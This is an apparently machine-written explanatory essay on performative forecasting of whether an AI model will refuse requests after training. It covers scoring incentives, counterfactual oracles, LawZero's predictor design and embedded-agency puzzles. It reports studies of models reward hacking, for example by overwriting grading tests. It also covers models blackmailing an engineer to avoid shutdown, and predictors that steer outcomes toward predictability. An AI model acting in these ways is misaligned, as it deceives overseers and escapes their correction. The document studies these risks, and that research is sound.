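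A forecaster who doesn't know the developer's threshold is in a better position, at least formally. If the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere from 40% to 60%, the forecaster's estimate of the chance falls steadily from 90% to 30% as the announced forecast rises across that range, and the two are equal at 52.5%. But they are equal only because the forecaster is uncertain about the threshold. The developer has a particular threshold, so after the announcement the actual chance is either 90% or 30%.

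There can also be more than one self-consistent forecast. Suppose a forecast below 50% makes the team give up on safety work for B, leaving a 30% chance of refusal, while a forecast of 50% or more attracts extra staff who raise it to 95%. Then 30% and 95% are both self-consistent, and a forecaster who publishes either will be right. Heitzig considers this the more serious problem, because the question doesn't determine which forecast to give, and the forecaster's choice affects what happens. A continuous f has only one self-consistent forecast if its slope stays between −L and L for some L below 1, as it does for the developer who corrects gradually.

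### Performative prediction

In 2020, Perdomo and colleagues brought the problem into machine learning under the name performative prediction. They studied models whose use changes the data they are later applied to. For example, a lender that predicts a borrower will default, and so charges more interest, may make the default more likely.

*Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) applies the concepts of performative stability and performative optimality to forecasts. A performatively stable forecast gets the best expected score given the probability it brings about. Under a strictly proper scoring rule, where honesty is the only best policy if the report has no influence, a forecast is stable exactly when it is self-consistent, meaning that it matches the probability it brings about. A performatively optimal forecast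 gets the best expected score when its influence on the outcome is counted. The two can differ, so someone who pays a forecaster for accuracy may not get the self-consistent forecast.

### What the score rewards

Count a refusal as 1 and compliance as 0, and charge the forecaster the squared difference between p and the result. The expected charge is

E(p) = (p − f(p))² + f(p) · (1 − f(p))

As in Ilyas and Engstrom's division of the error, the first term comes from the forecast and the second from the randomness of the result, which is largest when the chance is 50%. If the forecast has no influence on the result, the second term is fixed and the forecaster does best by reporting honestly. A performative forecast can change the second term, so a forecaster may gain by misreporting slightly if that makes the result easier to predict.

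If the developer corrects gradually, a forecast of 61.1% has the lowest expected penalty, even though the chance of refusal is then 65.6%. The developer responds to the low forecast by adding a few more refusals, which moves the chance further from 50%. The table compares this with the other two reactions.

| Chance of refusal after the forecast | Self-consistent forecasts | Report with the lowest expected charge | Chance after that report |
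|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 − 0.4p | 64.3% | 61.1% | 65.6% |
| 90% if p is below 50%, otherwise 30% | None | 50% | 30% |
| 30% if p is below 50%, otherwise 95% | 30% and 95% | 95% | 95% |

A forecast of 50% receives a penalty of exactly 0.25 whatever happens, and when no forecast is self-consistent, the forecaster can do no better than that. When two forecasts are self-consistent, both are honest, but the expected penalty is 0.3 · 0.7 = 0.21 for the forecast of 30% and only 0.95 · 0.05 = 0.0475 for the forecast of 95%. The score therefore favours the outcome in which the model nearly always refuses.

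That happens to be what this developer wants, but the score rewards only predictability. If the two self-consistent forecasts were 5% and 70%, the penalties would be 0.0475 and 0.21, so the forecaster would score best by announcing 5%, which would lead to a model that almost always complies.

Where f is smooth, setting the derivative of E(p) to zero shows how far the best report is from the truth:

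p − f(p) = f′(p) · (p − 1/2)

Here f′(p) is the slope of the reaction function. A best report between 0 and 1 can be honest only if the slope there is zero or the report is exactly 50%. Oesterheld and colleagues prove similar results for scoring rules in general. For any strictly proper rule, they construct a reaction function whose only self-consistent forecast is not the best report. They also show that if the reaction function is drawn at random from a suitably varied family of smooth functions, a best report strictly between 0 and 1 has zero probability of being self-consistent.

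If L is the steepest slope of f, the function from the report to the resulting chance, then under squared error the best report p differs from that chance by at most L · |p − 1/2|, and so never by more than L/2. With L = 0.4, the difference is at most 20 percentage points. If L is below 1, the report is also within L/(1 − L) · |p − 1/2| of the single self-consistent forecast.

An error that large can occur. Suppose the forecast encourages the developer instead of causing complacency, so that f(p) = 0.4 + 0.4p. The self-consistent forecast is 66.7%, but the forecaster minimizes its expected penalty by announcing that refusal is certain, after which the model has an 80% chance of refusing. In simulations with linear reaction functions, Oesterheld and colleagues found that some cases reached both limits for every slope up to 0.5.

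In other cases the incentive is too weak to matter much. For the developer who corrects gradually, reporting 61.1% instead of 64.3% lowers the expected penalty only from 0.2296 to 0.2278. A forecaster comparing the two by trial and error would need about 71,000 forecasts of each kind for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% level. Few forecasters will have that much feedback, although one who knows f can calculate the better report. The gap between 0.21 and 0.0475 is much easier to detect.

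A different scoring rule can help when there are only two outcomes. For any limit on the slope of f, Oesterheld and colleagues construct a rule under which the best report is as close as desired to the chance that results from it. They also prove that under every rule with this guarantee, the penalty for misreporting varies enormously with p. A forecaster might lose millions of dollars for an error near 67% but only a few cents for the same error near 50%. Such a rule would also still favour one self-consistent forecast over another.

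With three or more outcomes, such as refusing, complying and giving a partial answer, no proper scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small for every reaction function with a given maximum slope. In a simulation with five outcomes and 948 random reaction functions, the best-scoring report under the quadratic rule was on average 0.10 away from the true probabilities, measured as the straight-line distance between the two sets of five numbers. The simulated worlds were highly simplified, and nobody has measured a real developer's reaction function. That would be difficult because the forecaster announces only one figure per training choice, and no one can observe what would have happened if the figure had been different.

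### Predictions in the training text

A forecast can affect a model even if the model's developer never reads it, because developers take much of their training text from the internet. In 2025 the researcher Alexander Turner, who writes as TurnTrout, warned in *Self-fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI models* that training a model on predictions that AI will behave badly could help make those predictions true. Turner has said the idea is still "pretty hypothetical", according to Transformer's *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem*.

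One experiment comes close to testing the effect of a forecast. In *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, Hu, Wright and colleagues generated two sets of documents about Anthropic's model Claude. One set described Claude as prone to reward hacking, which means getting a high reward in a way that violates the intent of the request. The other said that Claude never does this. Neither set contained examples of the behaviour. They continued training several pre-trained models on one set or the other, then tested the models on tasks with an incentive to cheat.

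In the largest model of one series, the rate of reward hacking rose from 4.7% to 9.1% after the first set, or fell to 3.5% after the second. In Haiku, a separate model, it rose from 4.1% to 7.2% or fell to 2.9%. However, the first set didn't raise the rate in the second-largest model, and the second set didn't lower it in the smallest, which often gave incoherent answers. When the researchers added more realistic later training to Haiku, the most harmful effects, such as overwriting the tests that grade a program, almost disappeared, but some smaller effects remained.

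Tice and colleagues instead trained their models from scratch. The models had 6.9 billion weights and trained on about 550 billion tokens, of which the synthetic documents made up about 1%. A model trained on data with most discussion of AI filtered out chose the misaligned option 31% of the time, compared with 45% for the model trained on unfiltered text, so ordinary writing about AI may already affect how models behave.

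The headline figures of 9% and 51% come from questions for which the researchers had written matching documents. On 1,503 questions without matching documents, training on text about well-behaved AI still lowered the rate of misaligned choices from 40% to 6%, but training on text about badly behaved AI left it at 40%. All the models then went through the same fine-tuning and preference training. With a prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour, the model trained on text about well-behaved AI chose the misaligned option 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary model. The model trained on text about badly behaved AI now did better than the ordinary one. Gloomy predictions in early training didn't reliably come true in the finished model, possibly because later training can correct a behaviour more easily if the earlier training included many examples of it.

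Tice and colleagues had the resources for only one run per condition, and their test used two-option questions. Going by the refusal studies described earlier, the gap between 45% and 9% is far larger than a change of seed would produce, but the gap between 45% and 51% is not.

Findings differ on when the text has to appear in training. In Tice and colleagues' experiment, adding it only in the last 1% of the base model's training worked almost as well as adding it throughout. After the later training stages, the misalignment rate was 15.2% when the text was added late and 13.2% when it was added throughout. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) reports that late insertion was less effective. The two findings could both be right, because that project used a different kind of text, adding first-person reflections on values to about 10% of the pre-training documents.

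Anthropic has used the effect deliberately. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) trained models on stories about AIs that behave admirably and on documents about Claude's constitution, which states the values Anthropic wants Claude to have. In tests where a model could blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down, this training reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, even though the stories were not about blackmail. In a related experiment, the improvement lasted through reinforcement learning aimed at harmlessness. But documents that explain why an action is right do more than predict it, so this result is weaker evidence about forecasts than Hu and colleagues' result.

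Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) give the most reason for scepticism in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*. They invented a world in which AI clerks assign crews to trading ships, either by following a charter of fair rules or by choosing the cheapest crew. They trained a model on 190 million tokens about clerks who follow the charter, then fine-tuned it on 8,192 examples in which both policies gave the same answer. When the policies later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. Replacing 164 of the examples with ones that favoured the cheapest crew reduced this to 13%.

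The documents also had much less influence under reinforcement learning without written reasoning, where they raised the rate of following the charter by 8 percentage points, compared with 34 for the same model under fine-tuning on examples. Baines and colleagues mostly used one seed per condition and a simple artificial task. They also cite an OpenAI study by Korbak and colleagues in which the effects of such documents tended to disappear after training in reasoning.

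The amount of text matters to a forecaster as much as the direction of the effect. Tice and colleagues added about 5.5 billion tokens, roughly the length of four million 1,000-word articles. One published forecast about B will hardly change a model trained on it along with billions of other documents, so the forecast's reaction function is almost flat along this route. A prediction could have a noticeable effect if thousands of people repeat it for years or if a developer deliberately copies it into the data. The 164 examples show that a small amount of text can have a large effect late in training, but they demonstrated a choice rather than predicting one.

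### When the model forecasts itself

The developer could also ask the checkpoint whether it will refuse after training on B. Its answer can influence the run if the developer acts on it or includes the conversation in later training data. A model's expectations about itself might also affect its behaviour even if nobody asks about them.

Kutasov and colleagues suspect that when safety training doesn't cover a situation, a model falls back on what its pre-training text suggests an AI would do. In one of their tests, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. This fits their explanation, because safety training had shaped the character called Claude and not AIs in general.

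*Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) extends the argument, suggesting in an appendix that a model's expectations at the start of fine-tuning could determine whether it becomes sincerely well behaved or only pretends to be. The model might expect an "AI assistant" to be either kind of character. Both would give the same answers during fine-tuning, so the training would not push the model from one to the other. This is a conjecture, and it is hard to test because the two kinds of model would behave identically throughout training.

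If such expectations guide behaviour, asking a model about them may not reveal them. In Baines and colleagues' experiment, two models followed the charter 90% and 13% of the time but endorsed it about equally in conversation. Kutasov and colleagues found that even Claude Opus 4.5 gave different answers depending on whether they asked what Claude thinks or what "you" think. A checkpoint's answer about its future conduct, already a poor forecast, is therefore also weak evidence of any inner forecast.

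It is also unclear whether a model would consider the effects of its own predictions. In *Conditioning Predictive Models*, Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) consider a model trained to predict historical text. Its predictions never affected that text, so training neither rewarded nor penalised it for considering their effects. How it would handle a question about its own future therefore depends on how it happens to generalise. However, the text includes people reasoning about the effects of their own predictions, and some of it may have been influenced by an earlier version of the same model.

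If the model does consider its influence and aims for accuracy, Hubinger and colleagues expect it to prefer outcomes that are stable and easy to predict. A model that forecasts a fall in the stock market, for example, can prompt sales that make the forecast come true. They consider this preference dangerous because a predictable world is not necessarily a good one. Squared error creates the same preference between forecasts of 30% and 95%, but here the model might acquire it even if no one scores a performative forecast.

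### When scores feed back into training

Suppose a forecasting model makes one forecast for each of many similar training choices, and a training program updates the forecasting model after each result. The forecasts it ends up making depend on how the updates use the results.

One method treats each result x, which is 1 or 0, as a fixed fact to fit:

p(new) = p − 2η · (p − x)

On average this moves the forecast toward f(p), so it settles only where f(p) = p. If the developer corrects gradually and the steps are small, the forecasts settle near 64.3%. When there are two self-consistent forecasts, they usually settle near the one on the same side of 50% as the first forecast. Oesterheld and colleagues prefer methods of this kind because the outcome then depends on the starting point rather than the score, though it may still be the worse of the two.

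If no forecast matches the chance of refusal it produces, small updates keep the forecast near 50%. The forecast is just below 50% about a third of the time, when the chance of refusal is 90%, and at or just above 50% the rest of the time, when the chance is 30%. Over many runs the model refuses half the time, so the forecaster looks perfectly calibrated even though the chance of refusal was never 50% in any run.

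Reinforcement learning would instead reward forecasts for scoring well, including any gain from influencing the result. With enough exploration and feedback, forecasts move toward 61.1% for the developer who corrects gradually, and toward 95% when both 30% and 95% are self-consistent.

The incentive is stronger when the same model makes the forecast and then receives the request. Let r be its chance of refusing. The expected squared error is

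r · (1 − p)² + (1 − r) · p²

and it changes with r at the rate 1 − 2p. Suppose the model refuses 40% of the time and forecasts exactly that. Changing the forecast alone can't improve the score, but refusing less often can, because the rate is +0.2. If the program reinforces the answer along with the forecast, the model will refuse less, its forecast will follow, and the rate will grow as p falls. Left to run, this ends with a model that never refuses and correctly says so. A model that starts with both numbers at 60% moves the other way, until it always refuses.

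A separate reward for refusing harmful requests could outweigh this pull, which is weak when the forecast is near 50%. The program could also apply the score only to the forecast. But the forecast and the answer come from the same weights, so training one can still change the other. Blandfort and Pawar found this when they trained models on records of the models' own behaviour.

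## Answering despite the forecast's own effect

If a score depends on a result that the forecast can influence, the forecaster gains by making that result easier to predict. Researchers have proposed three ways to avoid this, and each changes the question the forecaster answers. In the first, the forecaster estimates how likely the model would be to refuse if nobody read the forecast. In the second, it estimates how likely a refusal would be after each possible announcement, and a separate program decides what to announce. In the third and newest, it gives a set of probabilities that stays correct however the reader acts on it.

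### Scoring only unread answers

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, describe a design called the counterfactual oracle. An oracle here is an AI system that can only answer questions. Most of the time, people read its answer and the oracle earns nothing, whether it was right or wrong. Occasionally, at random, a program erases the answer before anyone sees it, waits for the real result and rewards the oracle for accuracy:

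reward = I · S(Y, o)

Here o is the answer, Y is the quantity in question and S is a proper scoring rule. I is 1 if the program erased the answer and 0 if people read it. The oracle does best by reporting the expected value of Y given that nobody reads the answer. An erased answer can't affect Y, so the scoring distortion described earlier disappears.

*Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams. Part I* (2019) describes the same design, with a coin toss selecting one of two modes. In read mode, the answer can change the world but receives no reward, and in reward mode, it can receive a reward but has no effect on the world. In neither mode can the answer affect the reward by changing the world.

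For training set B, the oracle should answer 70%, because that is the chance of refusal when nobody reacts to a forecast. It would give the same answer even if announcing 95% would raise the chance of refusal to 95%.

However, the developer must commit to training on B, unedited, whenever the program erases the forecast for B. Armstrong and O'Rourke give the example of asking whether a medical treatment will work. The answer is useful only if doctors actually try the treatment when the program erases the answer. If the program erases one forecast in a hundred, the oracle gets on average one score per hundred questions, so a developer who makes a few large runs a year would almost never score it.

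*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (Holtman, 2021) proposes a version in which no answers are actually erased. The oracle plans its answer for an imagined world where people always see a blank screen, then displays that answer in the real world. The developer loses no forecasts, but the oracle has to predict how people react to a blank screen without having observed it. Holtman suggests learning from occasions when people received an answer to an unrelated question, since that told them as little about the question at hand as a blank screen would have.

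*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) identifies a related difficulty with asking a system to assume that its output has no influence. The chance of refusal given an unread forecast is

P(refusal and unread) / P(unread)

If the system's training data rule out an unread forecast, the probability of one is zero. Conditioning on an unread forecast then means dividing by zero, and any answer could pass as correct. Occasionally erasing a real forecast before anyone reads it keeps that probability above zero.

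### The wrong world

Armstrong and O'Rourke tested their design in a simulation with 26 fictional companies. If nobody sees the forecast, the companies earn profits of 25, 24 and so on down to 0. If people do see it, investors and customers react, and a company that would have earned x earns

0.7x + 0.6p

where p is the announced forecast. The oracle was a small neural network that learned only from erased cases, and its error in those cases fell to zero. Its error in the announced cases did not.

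Once trained, the oracle announces x and the company earns 0.7x + 0.6x = 1.3x, so the forecast is still too low by 30% of x. For a company that would have earned 6, the oracle announces 6 and the profit is 7.8. Announcing 7.8 instead would raise the profit to 8.88. A self-consistent forecast p must satisfy p = 0.7x + 0.6p, so p = 1.75x, or 10.5 for this company.

Heitzig objects to questions that ask what would happen if no one learned the answer, because that assumption is false once someone reads it. If the result depends on what the reader believes, the answer describes a situation different from the real one.

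How much this matters depends on what the reader wants to know. An investor looking for the most profitable company can still choose correctly, because 1.3x ranks the companies in the same order as x. A developer comparing datasets A and B as they stand needs the figures that would hold if nobody read the forecast, 10% and 70%, because these describe the datasets rather than the developer's reaction to a number. But 70% is a poor forecast of the model the developer will get. If a high forecast leads the developer to remove safety data, as in one earlier example, announcing 70% reduces the chance of refusal to 30%.

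### Other predictors in the imagined world

Erasing one oracle's answer doesn't remove the influence of other forecasters. Armstrong and O'Rourke warn against putting the same question to a second oracle after erasing the first one's answer. If the first oracle predicts that this will happen, it will forecast what happens after people read the second oracle's answer. Suppose announcing either a 30% or a 95% chance that B produces a refusal would make that figure come true, and the second oracle tends to announce 95%. The first oracle's best answer is then 95%, even though the chance would be 70% if nobody read any forecast.

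People rarely ignore a powerful predictor, so Hubinger and colleagues warn that a model told to assume its answer will be ignored may infer a strange cause, such as a deceptive AI having already taken over. They suggest that people instead commit in advance to ignoring the answer if a random number generator produces a certain value. The model could then attribute the ignored answer to chance, provided it treats the generator as reliable.

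Predictors elsewhere may still be trying to guess the model's answer and may expect people to read it. Similar models raise the same problem. Suppose the developer averages the answers of ten nearly identical predictors, and the program erases one of them. The erased answer has no effect on the result, but if that predictor assumes the other nine will answer as it does, it may again prefer 95% to 30%.

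Hubinger and colleagues conclude that the imagined world probably has to be one without powerful AI systems. This might work for a question about medicine, but a developer can hardly ask how a large language model would behave after training on B in a world without large language models. Their argument is theoretical and concerns predictors that reason about one another. For a simple forecaster trained on past runs, the practical danger is what Armstrong and O'Rourke describe, and the developer can avoid it by not consulting another forecaster after an erasure.

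### Treating the released forecast as an intervention

The second design comes from LawZero, a nonprofit research organisation founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes a predictor, Q, that estimates probabilities from a fixed dataset. A separate program, the Scaffold, decides which of Q's estimates to release.

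The dataset separates facts from claims. If someone writes in a forum post that B makes models refuse, the dataset records that they wrote this on a certain date, and the predictor has to infer whether the claim is true. The predictor is trained to match the Bayesian posterior, the probabilities that follow from a starting set of beliefs and the data. It is not rewarded for how the world turns out after the Scaffold releases a forecast.

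The predictor must still be able to predict the effects of its own forecasts. Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues explain in *The Scientist AI* that during training the predictor is asked how likely an event would be if it answered q, even though its actual answer may be different. It treats the released answer as an intervention, so a forecast of 30% for B can change what the developer does next but is not evidence about what B already contains. For the developer who corrects gradually, the correct answer is 70% if q is 50% and 62% if q is 70%. Each question has a single correct answer given the data, and the predictor never has to find a self-consistent forecast.

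The Scaffold does that. For an event y in context x, it looks for a value q that satisfies

q = Q(y | x, do(released answer = q))

A forecast meets this condition if the predictor still endorses it after accounting for the effect of releasing it. For the gradual developer, that forecast is again 64.3%.

If no value satisfies the condition, the Scaffold can release one that comes close. For the developer who produces a 90% chance of refusal after a forecast below 50% and a 30% chance otherwise, the mismatch is smallest at a forecast of exactly 50%, where it is 20 percentage points. A forecast just below 50% misses by about 40 percentage points.

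If several values are self-consistent, the Scaffold must choose among them by explicit criteria that people can audit. One criterion Bengio and colleagues suggest is a lower predicted chance of harm. If compliance counts as harm and refusal forecasts of 30% and 95% are both self-consistent, the Scaffold would release 95%. Between 5% and 70%, it would release 70%, whereas a forecaster rewarded under squared error would announce 5%.

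A further check, the Guardrail, withholds a forecast if releasing it would raise the log-odds of harm by more than a set limit, compared with releasing no forecast. Suppose the chance of compliance is 30% if the Scaffold releases nothing. Releasing the 30% forecast would raise that chance to 70%, an increase of 1.69 in log-odds. A Guardrail with a limit of 1 would therefore block the 30% forecast. It would allow the 95% forecast, which lowers the chance of compliance to 5%.

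The criterion can determine which forecast the Scaffold gives, and LawZero's documents don't settle on one. Fornasiere and colleagues suggest choosing the forecast that commits the least about the future. If that means the one closest to 50%, the Scaffold would pick 30% over 95%, whereas minimising harm would mean picking 95%. Using a stated criterion is still better than letting a forecaster make the choice unnoticed, because the developer can read the criterion and object to it.

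### Training without a stake in the outcome

Bengio and colleagues call the central requirement consequence-invariance. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* explains it as a ban on any training signal that depends on the downstream effects of the predictor's output. The ban also covers less obvious cases, such as keeping whichever checkpoint made the most accurate forecasts after release.

One example in the paper shows what this should prevent. A number moves up or down by one at each step, and the chance that it moves up equals the released forecast, as long as the forecast is between 25% and 75%. Any forecast in that range would be correct, so accuracy alone doesn't determine which to give. A predictor could steer the number toward 5 without losing accuracy by forecasting 75% whenever the number was below 5 and 25% whenever it was above.

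In this example, swapping up and down changes neither the laws of motion nor the starting beliefs. A consequence-invariant predictor must respect that symmetry, so if it forecasts a 75% chance of moving up from −4, it must forecast a 25% chance of moving up from 4. It therefore can't push the number toward 5 from both sides. It could still push the number toward 0, because the swap leaves 0 unchanged.

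Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that exception and say that the strength of the protection depends on how many such symmetries the real world has, which they do not analyse. Refusal and compliance are not symmetric the way up and down are, so the example gives little assurance about a forecast for B.

### When later datasets include the effects

The ban applies within one training run. Bengio and colleagues allow people to add what happened after a forecast to the next predictor's dataset as an ordinary observation. Influencing that dataset does not benefit the current predictor, because its own dataset is fixed. But successive runs can still form a loop, because one predictor's forecasts can affect the data used to train the next.

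Suppose each new predictor learns B's latest refusal rate but not which forecast came before it. With the gradual developer, the forecasts start at 70% and soon settle near the self-consistent 64.3%. With the developer who switches at 50%, the first forecast of 70% leads to a rate of 30%, so the next predictor forecasts 30%. That forecast leads to a rate of 90%, and a forecast of 90% leads back to 30%. From the second forecast on, every forecast is wrong by 60 points, even though every training run rewarded only fitting the data.

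Recording each forecast with its result should prevent this, and a dataset that notes who said what and when is well suited to storing both. A later predictor could then learn how the developer reacts, but only to forecasts that the Scaffold had released. If the Scaffold always chose 95%, the records would not show what happens after a forecast of 30%. They might not show what happens without a forecast either, because the Guardrail withholds forecasts when it expects harm, and those cases may differ from the rest. Withholding a few forecasts at random, as in the counterfactual oracle, would provide a fair comparison.

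Selection between predictors is harder to control. *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) points out that economic competition or other selection pressures can lead to forecasts that exploit their own influence, even if no training signal rewards this. Suppose two companies sell forecasts to developers for whom both 30% and 95% are self-consistent, and one company's system always announces 30% while the other's always announces 95%. Both are honest, but the second has a much lower expected penalty, and about two dozen forecasts from each would usually be enough to reveal the difference. Customers who choose the more accurate system will therefore favour the one that makes the world more predictable. A rule about how each company trains its predictor doesn't prevent this.

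### What the safety argument assumes

Bengio and colleagues also argue that training is unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor, meaning one whose forecasts would substantially raise the chance of a specified harm despite the Guardrail. Their theorem gives the bound

P(dangerous) ≤ C · R

Randomly initialised predictors are grouped by how far their answers are from the posterior, and R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group. C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. The proof is short if C is assumed to be finite, so the argument depends on whether C and R are small.

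They argue that R is small because serious harm would take many coordinated mistakes. In their example, a chatbot gradually damages the mental health of 100 users, which would require the Guardrail to make 100 wrong judgements for each user. If each error had a 1% chance and the errors were independent, the chance of all 10,000 would be 10^(−20,000). The theorem doesn't assume independence, and they give the figure only for a sense of scale. But the figure depends heavily on independence, because if one mistaken belief caused all 10,000 errors, the chance would be 1%.

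They argue that C is small because training has no signal pointing toward dangerous predictors. Nobody can calculate C or R in practice. Searching for dangerous predictors could show that R is too large, but failing to find any would not prove that R is small.

Other parts of the design are also untested. The paper lists requirements for separating facts from claims but gives no finished method. Fornasiere and colleagues say that getting accurate answers to questions of the form "if you answered q" is still an open problem. Bengio and colleagues suggest setting up small artificial situations in which forecasts affect results and adding these to the dataset. Experiments would be needed to show whether a predictor would generalise from such cases to a developer's decisions about safety data.

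Even if its assumptions hold, the theorem covers harms that require many coordinated errors. It doesn't cover honest mistakes caused by too little data or computing power, such as a single bad forecast about B. The argument therefore gives a reason to expect that the predictor isn't steering the developer, but no reason to expect that its figure for B is accurate.

### Reporting a set of probabilities

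Heitzig lets the forecast affect the outcome but doesn't have the oracle choose between self-consistent answers. In his example, a founder asks how likely her startup is to succeed, and her investors, whose support depends on the answer, will also read it. Announcing 10%, 80% or 90% would make that figure correct, although 80% is unstable because a slightly different forecast would lead away from it. Heitzig's oracle reports a set of probabilities rather than picking one of the three.

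A set needs its own test of self-consistency. If f(C) is the chance of success after the oracle announces the set C, requiring only that f(C) lies in C is too weak. The set containing only 10% and the set containing only 90% both pass, so someone would still have to choose between them. The range from 0% to 100% also passes, but it gives no information about the chance of success.

Heitzig therefore also considers readers who narrow the answer down. Someone told "10% to 40%" might act as if the answer had been 40%, or 10% to 20%. The operator F collects the results of all such readings:

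F(C) = { f(C′) : C′ is a subset of C }

A set C is strongly self-consistent if F(C) = C, meaning that every way of reading the answer C leads to a probability in C, and every probability in C results from some reading. Enlarging C never removes anything from F(C), because a larger set has more subsets. The Knaster-Tarski theorem guarantees that an operator with this property has a smallest fixed point, which the oracle reports.

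The oracle can build this set in steps, starting with the empty set, which amounts to giving no answer. In the startup example, the chance of success with no answer is 40%, so the first step gives {40%}. Announcing 40% would lead to a 31% chance, so the second step gives {40%, 31%}. Announcing 31% alone would lead to 23%, and announcing 40% and 31% together would lead to 27%, so the third step gives {40%, 31%, 27%, 23%}.

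If the process continues, it fills in everything from 10% to about 26% and leaves scattered points up to 40%. If the answer must be an interval, that interval is 10% to 40%. The answer never reaches 80% or 90% because the starting point of 40% is below the unstable value of 80%, and repeated announcements from there lead down to 10%.

Heitzig also defines a more even-handed version, the smallest strongly self-consistent set that contains the starting point and every self-consistent single forecast. For the startup, it runs from 10% to 90%. He leaves open which version is better. The narrower one is more useful, but it omits optimistic outcomes that a confident announcement could bring about, and it depends on what happens when the oracle gives no forecast. If the founder took the lack of a forecast as bad news, the starting point would be different.

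The table applies all three designs to training on B. It assumes that the chance of refusal is 70% when the developer sees no forecast, and that a developer who sees an interval acts on its midpoint.

| Chance of refusal after a forecast of p | Unread answer, and the chance if the developer reads it | Answers that meet LawZero's condition | Heitzig's smallest interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 − 0.4p | 70%, then 62% | 64.3% | 62% to 70% |
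| 90% if p is below 50%, otherwise 30% | 70%, then 30% | None | 30% to 90% |
| 30% if p is below 50%, otherwise 95% | 70%, then 95% | 30% and 95% | 70% to 95% |

The interval exists even in the second row, where no single forecast is self-consistent. A developer who acted on its midpoint of 60% would end up with a 30% chance of refusal, which is within the interval. In the first row, though, the interval is needlessly vague, because 64.3% is the only self-consistent forecast.

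### Using a wide interval

A wide interval can still settle a decision. If the chance of refusal under A is 10% whatever the forecaster announces, an interval of 30% to 90% for B shows that B is better. If the developer instead requires at least a 60% chance of refusal, the intervals in the first and third rows meet that requirement, but the one in the second row does not. Heitzig suggests that a safety check could use a set in this way to go ahead, refuse, or defer the decision, and the second row is a case for deferring.

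The width of the interval also reflects the developer's own plans. In this example, the forecaster knows exactly what would follow each announcement, so the range of 30% to 90% comes entirely from the developer's habit of changing the data in response, not from a poor understanding of B's effects. If the developer commits to training on B unedited, the chance of refusal is 70% whatever the forecaster announces, and Heitzig proves that in such cases the set shrinks to that one number.

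However, the developer should not rely on a single figure from the interval. Someone who reads "30% to 90%" and acts as if the answer were 90% will remove safety data and end up with a 30% chance of refusal. The forecast would still be correct, because it included 30%, but a warning about the effect of removing safety data would have helped this developer more.

Heitzig thinks his rule might let LawZero's Scaffold handle several self-consistent forecasts, although the Scaffold as described releases a single figure. Both designs are also difficult to put into practice. To calculate the set, the oracle needs estimates of how the developer would react to many announcements, including sets of probabilities that nobody has ever announced. Heitzig lists how to estimate these reactions as an open problem.

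## Forecasts about choices that are never carried out

A forecaster may have to estimate how a model would behave under a training option that the developer has already ruled out. Suppose the forecaster knows that the developer will train on A, but a colleague asks how likely the model would be to refuse after training on B. Theories of counterfactuals differ on whether any answer could be true. In practice, no later event will correct a bad estimate for B, and some ways of scoring forecasts reward bad estimates.

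### Conditioning on an option with no chance

A forecaster who is certain that the developer won't choose B faces the same division by zero as an oracle whose training data rule out an unread forecast. The usual definition, P(refusal | B) = P(refusal and B) / P(B), gives 0/0. The forecaster's beliefs must still satisfy the rule

P(refusal and B) = P(refusal | B) · P(B)

but this is now 0 = x · 0, which holds for every x. A forecaster can therefore answer 5% or 70% without contradicting anything else it believes.

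Hájek argued in 2003 that the ratio definition is at fault, since a conditional probability can be clear even when its condition has probability zero. This seems right for training. Someone who has watched seven of ten earlier B runs end in refusal has a good reason to say 70%, and still has it after learning that the developer has settled on A. Some philosophers therefore treat conditional probability as basic and derive the ratio formula from it for cases where the ratio is defined, as Easwaran explains in *Conditional Probabilities*. This approach allows the forecaster to say 70%, but it doesn't rule out saying 5% instead.

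The difficulty is much worse for some forecasters than for others. A forecaster with a causal model of training can work out the result of do(data = B) even if B has no chance of happening, and can check the model against other runs. A program that learns only by comparing its forecasts with the results of the developer's runs can do neither. If it starts out predicting a 5% chance of refusal under B and the developer always chooses A, it never receives an error for B, so its prediction stays at 5%.

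### The five-and-ten problem

The difficulty takes a stranger form when the forecaster is also the one choosing. Agent foundations is a field that studies how a decision-maker should reason when it is part of the world it is reasoning about. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, illustrate the difficulty with a program that can take either $5 or $10 and wants only money. The program knows its own code and the code of its small universe, which pays out whatever amount the program picks. It searches for proofs of sentences of the form

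"if I take the 5, I get x, and if I take the 10, I get y"

where x and y can be 0, 5 or 10. If it finds a proof in which x is greater than y, it takes the $5. Otherwise it takes the $10.

Given enough time to search, this program takes the $5, even though it looks like it will take the $10. Let S be the sentence "if I take the 5, I get 5, and if I take the 10, I get 0", and suppose that S has a proof. The program eventually finds the proof and takes the $5. The first half of S is then true, because the program takes the 5 and gets 5. The second half is also true, because in ordinary logic an "if" sentence is true whenever its condition is false, and the program does not take the 10.

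So if S has a proof, S is true, and the program can prove this about itself. Löb's theorem (1955) states that whenever a system can prove "if S has a proof, then S is true", it can also prove S. The program therefore finds a proof of S, and it takes the $5 because it has proved that taking the $10 would bring nothing. Demski and Garrabrant call such a conditional a spurious counterfactual. Similarly, a program choosing between datasets could prove that B would never produce a refusal, choose A for that reason, and thereby make its proof correct.

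Replacing the logician's "if" with Stalnaker's or Lewis's doesn't help, because both treat a counterfactual as true whenever its first half is impossible. For a program that can deduce its own choice, the other choice is logically impossible. Searching for short proofs first helps in the simple case, since the proof that taking 10 yields 10 is very short. But if the universe's code is rewritten so that it behaves identically but is harder to analyse, the shortest proof is again spurious.

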